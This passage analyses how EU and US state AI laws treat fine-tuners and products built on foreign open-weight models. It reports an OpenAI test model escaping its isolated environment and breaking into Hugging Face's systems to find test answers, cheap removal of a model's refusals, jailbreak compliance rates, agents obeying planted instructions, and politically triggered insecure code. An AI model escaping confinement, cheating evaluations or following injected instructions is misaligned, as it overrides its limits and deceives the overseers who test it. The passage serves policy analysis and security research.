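They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If the modified model gives a harmful answer and the original doesn't, the modifier is probably at fault.

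For many other errors they would rely on liability law. In one of their examples, a company connects a model to outdated maintenance manuals, and the model's advice leads to an injury. The tests that Article 55 requires would often compare the model's answers with the same outdated manuals and find no fault. The prospect of paying the injured worker gives the company a better reason to check the manuals.

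### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers many companies that the one-third rule leaves out. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and requires manufacturers to pay for death, injury and certain damage to property or data caused by a defect, even if they weren't careless. Each member state has to pass laws to implement the directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

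Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as a manufacturer. A change is substantial if it qualifies as such under product-safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and must create a hazard or make one worse.

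The directive sets no compute threshold, and the Commission states that its guidelines don't apply to liability law. B therefore can't defend itself by showing that it used only 0.1 percent of A's compute. B can also be liable without being a modifier, because it is the manufacturer of the triage software it sells under its own name. The clause on modifiers matters more to hospital C. If C retrained B's software in a way that B hadn't foreseen, C might become the manufacturer of the result.

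A modifier can escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part of the product that its change didn't affect. Someone who replaces a tractor's brakes can show this fairly easily if the engine fails. A fine-tuner will find it harder, because training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on many others. The fine-tuner's best evidence would be a comparison with the original model.

A's liability depends partly on how it released the model. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If A publishes its weights to attract customers to its paid services, a court might well treat this as commercial. Even if the directive doesn't apply to A, B can be liable for a defect in A's model, because a manufacturer that builds free software into its product is liable for defects in that software.

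The patient still has to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if the patient has shown that it is likely and technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. These powers reduce the risk that A, B and C will defeat a claim by blaming each other.

Hacker and Holweg want the directive and the AI Act to use the same test, so that every company that becomes a new provider also becomes a new manufacturer. This would be simpler for companies, and it works with their own test, because reviewing a modification's consequences can identify a dangerous change that took little compute. But if courts adopted the Commission's one-third indicator, a fine-tuner that made a model dangerous with a thousand examples could avoid both a manufacturer's liability and a provider's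 duties.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet enforce the duties for some older models that companies still fine-tune.

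The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission's vice-president for technology reportedly confirmed that its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Under the law, these requests go to providers, so a fine-tuner below the threshold would not normally receive one.

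In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In one recent incident, a model that OpenAI was testing escaped its isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for test answers. A recall would not reach B's copy of an open-weight model.

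B can now act against A, because a company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's provider has broken its duties, for example by withholding documentation. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the channel that the AI Office opened for this. The AI Office's general complaints form doesn't cover model providers' duties, so C couldn't use it to report A.

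The AI Office supervises model providers and systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. If A sold triage software built on its own model, the AI Office would oversee both the software and the model. A national authority supervises B's software, and would have to go through the AI Office to get A's technical documentation. Since a wrong ranking could come from either company's work, an investigation might need both authorities.

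*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under draft rules from October, the Commission would have five years to fine a provider, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. The extra time could matter for base models, because faults may appear only in products that other companies build later.

The Commission has said that it will review the guidelines when necessary and that its approach to modifiers may change. It could also change the rule without revising the guidelines, by changing the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because the limit for modifiers who don't know the original compute depends on it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. *EU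 Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, a modifier that didn't know the original compute could use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP on a systemic-risk model before becoming its provider, ten times the present limit.

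## State laws on large frontier developers, 2025 and 2026

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Wiener. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and follow them. It doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model, and it drops SB 1047's principle that an original developer has duties concerning every lightly modified copy of its model. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and Connecticut has passed a narrower one.

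### Who counts as a frontier developer

AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The law therefore does not cover a program that can only design poisons, however much computing was used to train it.

The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model. Without this rule, a company could stay below the threshold by dividing its training into stages.

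A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of computing on it. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A laboratory with little revenue of its own can therefore be a large frontier developer if it belongs to a high-revenue group.

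### Duties in two tiers

| Duty under SB 53 | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | None |
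| Warn an appropriate authority of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | None |
| Avoid materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | About compliance with its own safety plan |
| Protect employees who report serious dangers | No retaliation or gagging contracts | An anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates |
| Publish a safety plan and follow it | None | Review it every year; explain any material change within 30 days |
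| Tell the state about risks from using its models internally | None | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework, must cover ten topics. They include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, how it reduces the risks, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. SB 53 sets no minimum for any of them, so a company that promises little has few obligations under its plan. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required every covered developer to take reasonable care.

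The plan concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that does at least one of three things. It gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, it evades its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. These criteria do not include a mistake in hospital C's triage queue.

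Under SB 53, the attorney general can go to court to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large frontier developers. This may matter more to company A than the list of duties. A trained its model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is a frontier developer, but a company that gives its weights away may earn well under $500 million and so not count as a large one. A would then not need a safety plan. It would still have to publish a short factual report and disclose incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

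### Companies B and C, and the doubtful cases

Company B fine-tuned Company A's model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The modified model is still a frontier model because the compute count includes A's original training run. But B itself used only 0.3 percent of the threshold, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer and has none of a frontier developer's duties.

SB 53 doesn't expressly exempt fine-tuners, and a lawyer could argue that it covers B. A company is a frontier developer only if it has used enough computing to meet the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications add the original training run to any later fine-tuning. On this argument, B meets them with A's computing and its own combined.

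This argument makes the phrase about what the person "has used" nearly redundant, since the definition already requires that the person trained a frontier model. It also conflicts with the legislature's aim, stated in the findings at the start of the act, of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The "has used" phrase still appears in the codified version on CounselStack, a legal database.

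If a court did accept the argument, B would have only a few duties, because it earns far less than $500 million. It would have to publish a few facts about its model on its website, report critical incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk and follow the rules on employees. But a bank with $2 billion in revenue that fine-tuned A's weights to detect fraud would need a full safety plan, have to report regularly to the state and risk fines.

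A modifier certainly becomes a frontier developer in California if its own training exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The EU's one-third rule sets the same threshold for A's model, but a lower one for models trained with less compute. Someone who modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP normally becomes its provider in the EU after adding 10^25 FLOP of training, while California's threshold stays at 10^26.

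A frontier model can also exist without a frontier developer, because a company is a frontier developer only if it uses all the required computing itself. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and an unrelated company continues the training with 5 × 10^25. The model is above the threshold, but neither company used enough computing to have any duties. The same could happen with two subsidiaries of one group, because SB 53 adds together the revenue of affiliates but not their computing. A court might well refuse to let a group benefit if it split the training to avoid the duties.

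Hospital C has not trained a model, so it has no duties under SB 53, even if its revenue is above $500 million. A company that adds tools to A's model and sells the result as an agent has no duties under SB 53 either.

SB 53 also requires very little of A concerning B's version. None of the ten topics in the safety plan covers what other people may do to released weights, and the topic on security covers only unreleased ones. If someone used B's version in an attack that killed more than 50 people, A might have to report the incident, provided its release of the model had materially contributed, but B would not have to, even though it removed the safeguards.

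### New York's first version and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replace nearly the whole text and take effect on 1 January 2027.

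The original version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distillation cost more than $5 million. But the duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

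The distillation clause was therefore narrower than it looks, and would mostly have reached the cheap, capable models that rich laboratories make from their own larger ones. An independent company that spent $6 million distilling A's model would have made a frontier model but had no duties, while A would have had to meet the full requirements for a small version of its own model made for the same sum. B, which spent at most $330,000 on computing, was clearly outside the law.

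Beyond publication, the original required a large developer to build in appropriate safeguards and barred it from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Its testing procedure also had to examine whether people could raise the risk by modifying the model, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model. This last requirement came close to Williams and colleagues' recommendation to make original developers plan for likely modifications.

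The original also held a developer responsible for harm caused by another person only if the developer's own activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and a different design or better security could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The amendments removed all of this. The New York State Senate (2026) text adopts California's definitions almost word for word, including the phrase "has used, or intends to use", so B is not covered, for the same reason and with the same slight doubt. A distilled model now counts only if its own training passed 10^26 FLOP. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

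The new text also drops the original's rule that anyone who bought all of a developer's rights in a frontier model took over the developer's duties. A buyer that has never trained a frontier model doesn't fit the definition of a frontier developer, so it could own and sell access to a model above the threshold without having to publish a safety plan.

New York's law has several provisions that California's lacks. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or having good reason to believe it did. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will supervise the law and can write further rules on reporting and publication. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years.

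The filing requirement is registration, not a licence, because the office doesn't judge whether a model is safe. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and includes nothing about the model. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the office's costs, a trivial sum for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's law exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project. This origin-based exemption probably frees almost no one from the law's duties at present, because few universities could afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

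### Illinois and Connecticut

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that the House had passed it unanimously and that OpenAI endorsed it. The act copies most of the structure of California's law and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies as its main advance. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the rules on disclosure statements and employee protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and those on safety plans and audits a year later.

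| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement before operating | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Employee protections in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million for repeat violations |

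The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final enrolled act, sets out the details of the audit. The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and require the work to be done on its premises. The report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

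The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises and followed the act, but doesn't have to judge whether those promises were good enough or whether the model is safe. An audit would catch a developer that skipped a test listed in its plan, but not one that left the test out of the plan.

According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that regulate who may audit AI systems and set up a system of approved auditors. Unlike Illinois, which requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, California doesn't require any developer or deployer to hire one, though an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability. A California executive order of 18 September brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws.

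The engrossed Illinois text defines a frontier developer as anyone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using computing that meets the specifications, which again include the original run. It omits California's phrase about what the person has used. A company's own training probably still has to reach the threshold, since B didn't train anything "using" A's 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but a fine-tuner has weaker text to rely on in Illinois than in California or New York.

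Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes Connecticut's law as limited to internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers. Such a law helps if an employee notices a danger and is willing to report it. Because it does not require public safety plans, it gives outsiders nothing to compare with the company's conduct.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's requirements for developers took effect on 1 January 2026. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, reported in February that the state's Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official incident reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime.

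The first official numbers are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office must begin publishing a yearly account, anonymous and aggregated, of the incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Because SB 53 also exempts the individual reports from California's public records law, outsiders could judge compliance during the first year mainly from the documents that companies published.

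The legislature found that the major developers were already writing and publishing safety plans voluntarily before SB 53, so counting published plans would overstate its effect. The law made the plans compulsory, gave them a common list of topics and made breaking them an offence. There is some evidence that the state laws together have also changed what companies write. Mondaq's article on Illinois reports that OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House voted, and designed it to match the requirements of all three states. This evidence comes from only one company, which had endorsed the Illinois bill.

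A low incident count in January would also be hard to interpret because the definition is narrow. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

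An OpenAI test model broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers. If nobody was hurt, the break-in would be reportable only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. New York's original bill would have covered more incidents, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and the failure of a developer's technical controls, provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm.

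Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. The maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost A more than $20 million. Because the act doesn't require an audit, the state would also have trouble discovering that a company had ignored its own plan unless an employee came forward. This makes the whistleblower rules important to enforcement.

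### Why supporters accept the narrow scope

SB 53 leaves out small, specialised models, the same gap that Newsom criticised in SB 1047. According to the act's findings, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom nevertheless presented the law as a blueprint for other states. The gap is easier to defend in SB 53, which mainly collects information, than in a law presented as a way to prevent disasters.

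*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case for SB 53's approach. It argues that rules made too early may entrench methods that don't work, but that waiting too long may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions, while government bodies check what they disclose. The resulting evidence can then support better laws. The report calls the act "a critical first step" and says California still needs, among other things, stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

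Singer and colleagues treat the law's current scope as unsettled. They count which companies it should cover among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Three people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in that choice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic; Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, joined OpenAI; and Michael Chen joined California's Office of Emergency Services.

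*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, takes a similar position, though its publisher, the American Enterprise Institute, is usually wary of regulation. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. This reasoning supports covering only a few companies, because only the leading developers have made detailed commitments to enforce. It is a much weaker argument for exempting a modifier like B, which has usually made no commitments, but whose customers have no other way to learn whether its model still refuses dangerous requests.

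Supporters can also point out that the law's scope can change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It has to consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria are sensible, but they favour computing and revenue over measured abilities, which a developer learns only after training. The legislature would have to pass any changes.

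The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a definition that is too broad burdens fairly harmless models and one that is too narrow misses dangerous ones. A fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP can do both at once. If Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above the threshold by 2030 is right, the law will cover many ordinary models, while efficient small models and modified versions of large ones remain outside it.

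The plan to gather evidence first and legislate later is also weakest for modified models. The legislature expects to act when smaller companies begin to pose catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require those companies to provide information that would show when they do. For models below the threshold, SB 53 only encourages reports, and only from frontier developers. Members of the public can report a critical incident, but B's customers are unlikely to know that B's training has removed a safeguard. A short compulsory test of refusals, with the results sent to the office that receives incident reports, would provide much of the missing information without requiring B to write a safety plan.

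## Products built on another country's open-weight models, 2026

SB 53 requires almost nothing of a company that builds a product on someone else's model. That matters most when the original developer is abroad, where a state's attorney general can do little. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Their committees had investigated for seven months (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

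### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the three companies the committees studied. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American servers. An assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and a fine-tuned version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models for work that cost at least $5,000 in computing. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The third company, Anysphere, makes Cursor, a programming tool whose Composer models started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

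All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's finding that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when a company pays for access through a server, though the report doesn't estimate what it costs a company to run open weights itself. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* describes a DoorDash code-review system that sends hard tasks to an American frontier model and simpler ones to a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

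Nobody knows how common it is to build products on another country's open-weight models. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year, but one download can serve millions of customers or none. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60 percent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such figures could understate the total because they exclude companies that run the weights themselves. The figures could also overstate it, since people who use a router are probably more likely than most to shop around on price.

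Some government departments ban DeepSeek's models, but American companies may use Chinese models, as Slashdot noted in July. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies replied to Smalley at once, though Anysphere had told the committees that it would explore phasing the models out because of "geopolitical risk". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that he expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". DoorDash described a more careful approach, telling the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks that model files haven't been altered, and accepts only secure file formats.

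### From Kimi K2.5 to the programmer

Cursor's Composer is the best documented of these products. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 and then Kimi K2.5, and published the weights. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for other businesses, hosted Kimi K2.5. Its *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* describes supplying the infrastructure for Cursor's large-scale reinforcement learning. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. Cursor says it chose Kimi K2.5 because it did well on coding tests and runs efficiently.

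Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports that within hours a developer called Fynn had found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5" in data from Cursor's servers. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", and the company named the base model when it released Composer 2.5 in May. Kimi K2.5's licence requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Cursor was earning more than $2 billion a year, or over $160 million a month. Digital Applied (2026) describes the attribution question as publicly unresolved.

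No state frontier law seems to cover Composer 2.5. The compute for a training run is roughly six operations for each active weight and each token. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its weights at a time, and Digital Applied gives its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor's chart attributes 7.5 percent of Composer 2.5's compute to Kimi K2, 7.5 percent to Kimi K2.5 and the rest to Cursor. That puts the total near 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Even double this rough estimate would fall short of the state laws' threshold of 10^26. Moonshot would therefore have no duties for Kimi K2.5 under those laws even if it were based in San Francisco.

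SpaceX bought Cursor in August and, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), renamed it Grok Build on 30 November. SpaceX also owns xAI, which trained Grok-3, so the group almost certainly includes a large frontier developer. But California requires safety plans and model reports only for frontier models, and Composer 2.5 isn't one. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute, which would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The state laws would cover that model, so Cursor's product would come under them only once it no longer depended on a foreign base.

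| Company | Duty under the state frontier laws for this product | Can American authorities reach it? | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, original developer | None, because it used too little compute | Barely | Faults in its own data and training |
| Fireworks AI, host | None | Yes | Lost refusals, if it tested the models it runs |
| Cursor, modifier | None, because the total is below 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Differences between the base and its own version |
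| A software company that uses Composer | None | Yes | Bad code, but not where the fault began |

Cursor could find the most flaws in Composer, and ordinary negligence law gives it some reason to look. But Cursor says on its product page, *Composer*, that it trains the model on live users' reactions and releases improved versions several times a day, so one test before release would soon be out of date. Outsiders have less information, because *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists Composer 2.5's additional training data as undisclosed, and Cursor offers the model only through its own products. A customer who finds a flaw can still put the same request to the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public. If Kimi K2.5 makes the same mistake, the flaw probably started with Moonshot.

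### Who becomes the provider in the EU

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, Cursor would be the provider of Composer 2.5, because its own training used far more compute than the one-third threshold. Cursor would also have to count the compute Moonshot used, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 alone, at about 6 × 10^24, is under that threshold. If a coding model counts as general-purpose, which is likely for one that writes text, Cursor must test it for systemic risks and report serious incidents to the Commission, duties it does not have under California law.

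Airbnb's position is probably more typical. Unless Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen with more than a third of the compute used to train the original, Alibaba remains the model's only provider. The Commission treats a developer that publishes weights as having put the model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. It can ask Alibaba for documents and fine it, and Alibaba has reasons to respond because it has European customers.

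A foreign developer can avoid the EU's duties for model providers by clearly prohibiting the distribution and use of its model there. The Chinese company Tencent has published several of its Hunyuan models under licences that don't apply in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a company builds such a model into a system and sells that system in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider. A Spanish travel site that put an excluded model into its booking assistant would be responsible to the AI Office for a copyright policy and a summary of training data the site had never seen. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the site would also have the systemic-risk duties.

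The travel site can't realistically meet these duties, and using the model would also breach the developer's licence. In practice the rule is a warning to European companies not to use models whose developers have excluded the EU, and it gives the authorities someone to fine if they do. That is better than the American position, in which nobody has to answer for the model. But the rule applies only if the developer has excluded the EU. If a developer's licence allows European use and the developer then ignores the AI Office's letters, the duties stay with the developer, and the companies that build on its model don't take them on.

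### Weak safeguards

The House investigation of firms using Chinese AI has raised several risks with different causes and remedies. When it began in April, Moolenaar told Jones (2026) that China's "censorship regime" had trained these models and that they "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). The committees' letters also cited data exposure and dependence on Beijing, according to IANS's *US probes firms using Chinese AI, citing data exposure, censorship risks*.

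In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under US trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattack programs on its own. It performed about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee says that NIST, the US standards agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Bot Mutiny reports that testers weakened the model's safeguards for an estimated $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

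In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When the testers used a common trick for getting around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The testers also planted instructions in material that an AI agent would read, to see whether the agent would follow them instead of doing the user's task. Agents running on the DeepSeek model did so 12 times as often as those running on the American models.

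For a company like DoorDash the hijacking result matters more, since an agent that obeys a stranger's email can leak customers' data. The company can also fix this problem by limiting what the agent may do or by training it further. But the 94 percent figure is weak evidence about Chinese models in general, because Zhipu's newer one refused about 95 percent of harmful requests until somebody tampered with it. The two tests used different questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Removing refusals from American open models is also cheap, as the experiments on Llama showed. Zhipu's model stands out for how much it can do once the refusals are gone.

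American companies' choice of supplier does not affect that danger. The committees cite breaches in September and October at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The attacker would still have had access to that model if every company in California had stopped using Chinese models a year earlier.

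### Hidden behaviour

A model may also behave differently under conditions that a buyer wouldn't think to test. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published an experiment of this kind, which gave DeepSeek-R1 programming tasks with and without irrelevant political details. Without them, 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27 percent when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When asked to write software for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, the model refused 45 percent of the time, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

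CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line might have had side effects elsewhere, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted a weakness. Its explanation fits the research on emergent misalignment, where bad training in one subject worsens behaviour in others. The customer gets flawed code either way, but a side effect doesn't give the developer a secret way to trigger it.

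Uren calls the committees' treatment of this risk "a bit handwavy". The committees say ordinary evaluations may not detect the problem, and he replies that this is true of any AI system and that companies should plan for it wherever a model comes from. He is right about the planning, but it doesn't follow that all developers are equally likely to hide something. A Chinese company is subject to a government with its own reasons to want access to American systems. The committees also have a classified annex, so some of the evidence may not be public.

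DoorDash's check on model files would catch a copy that someone had altered on the way, but not a fault that the original developer had trained in. Reviewing the code that a model writes works against both. Further training may not remove a fault, because researchers who retrained misaligned models on good data found that some of the bad behaviour survived.

Data exposure is a separate issue. The House Select Committee on China (2025) accused DeepSeek of sending American users' data to the Chinese Communist Party, but that accusation concerned DeepSeek's own service. Weights running on an American server don't send anything to China by themselves, although an agent with internet access might if its training or instructions led it to. Airbnb's Qwen models run on servers in the United States.

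### Dependence on a foreign supplier

Depending on Chinese models would be a problem even if they were all safe. The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than network equipment because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. They add that state money lets Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

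Replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a phone network. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. A supplier can't switch off weights that a customer has already downloaded, but it can cut off access to models that run on its own servers. Domestic suppliers can do this too. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, then granted an extension that day with no stated end. A company that relies on open Chinese weights risks being stuck with an ageing model if the next one is closed or expensive, but it would have time to switch.

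Uren thinks the larger danger is commercial, that American laboratories will lose to Chinese models that are good enough and far cheaper. On the ranking the committees used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Testing models for safety would not address that danger. The committees' proposed American open-weight initiative is more relevant. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* describes it as combining public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

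### Banning models by nationality

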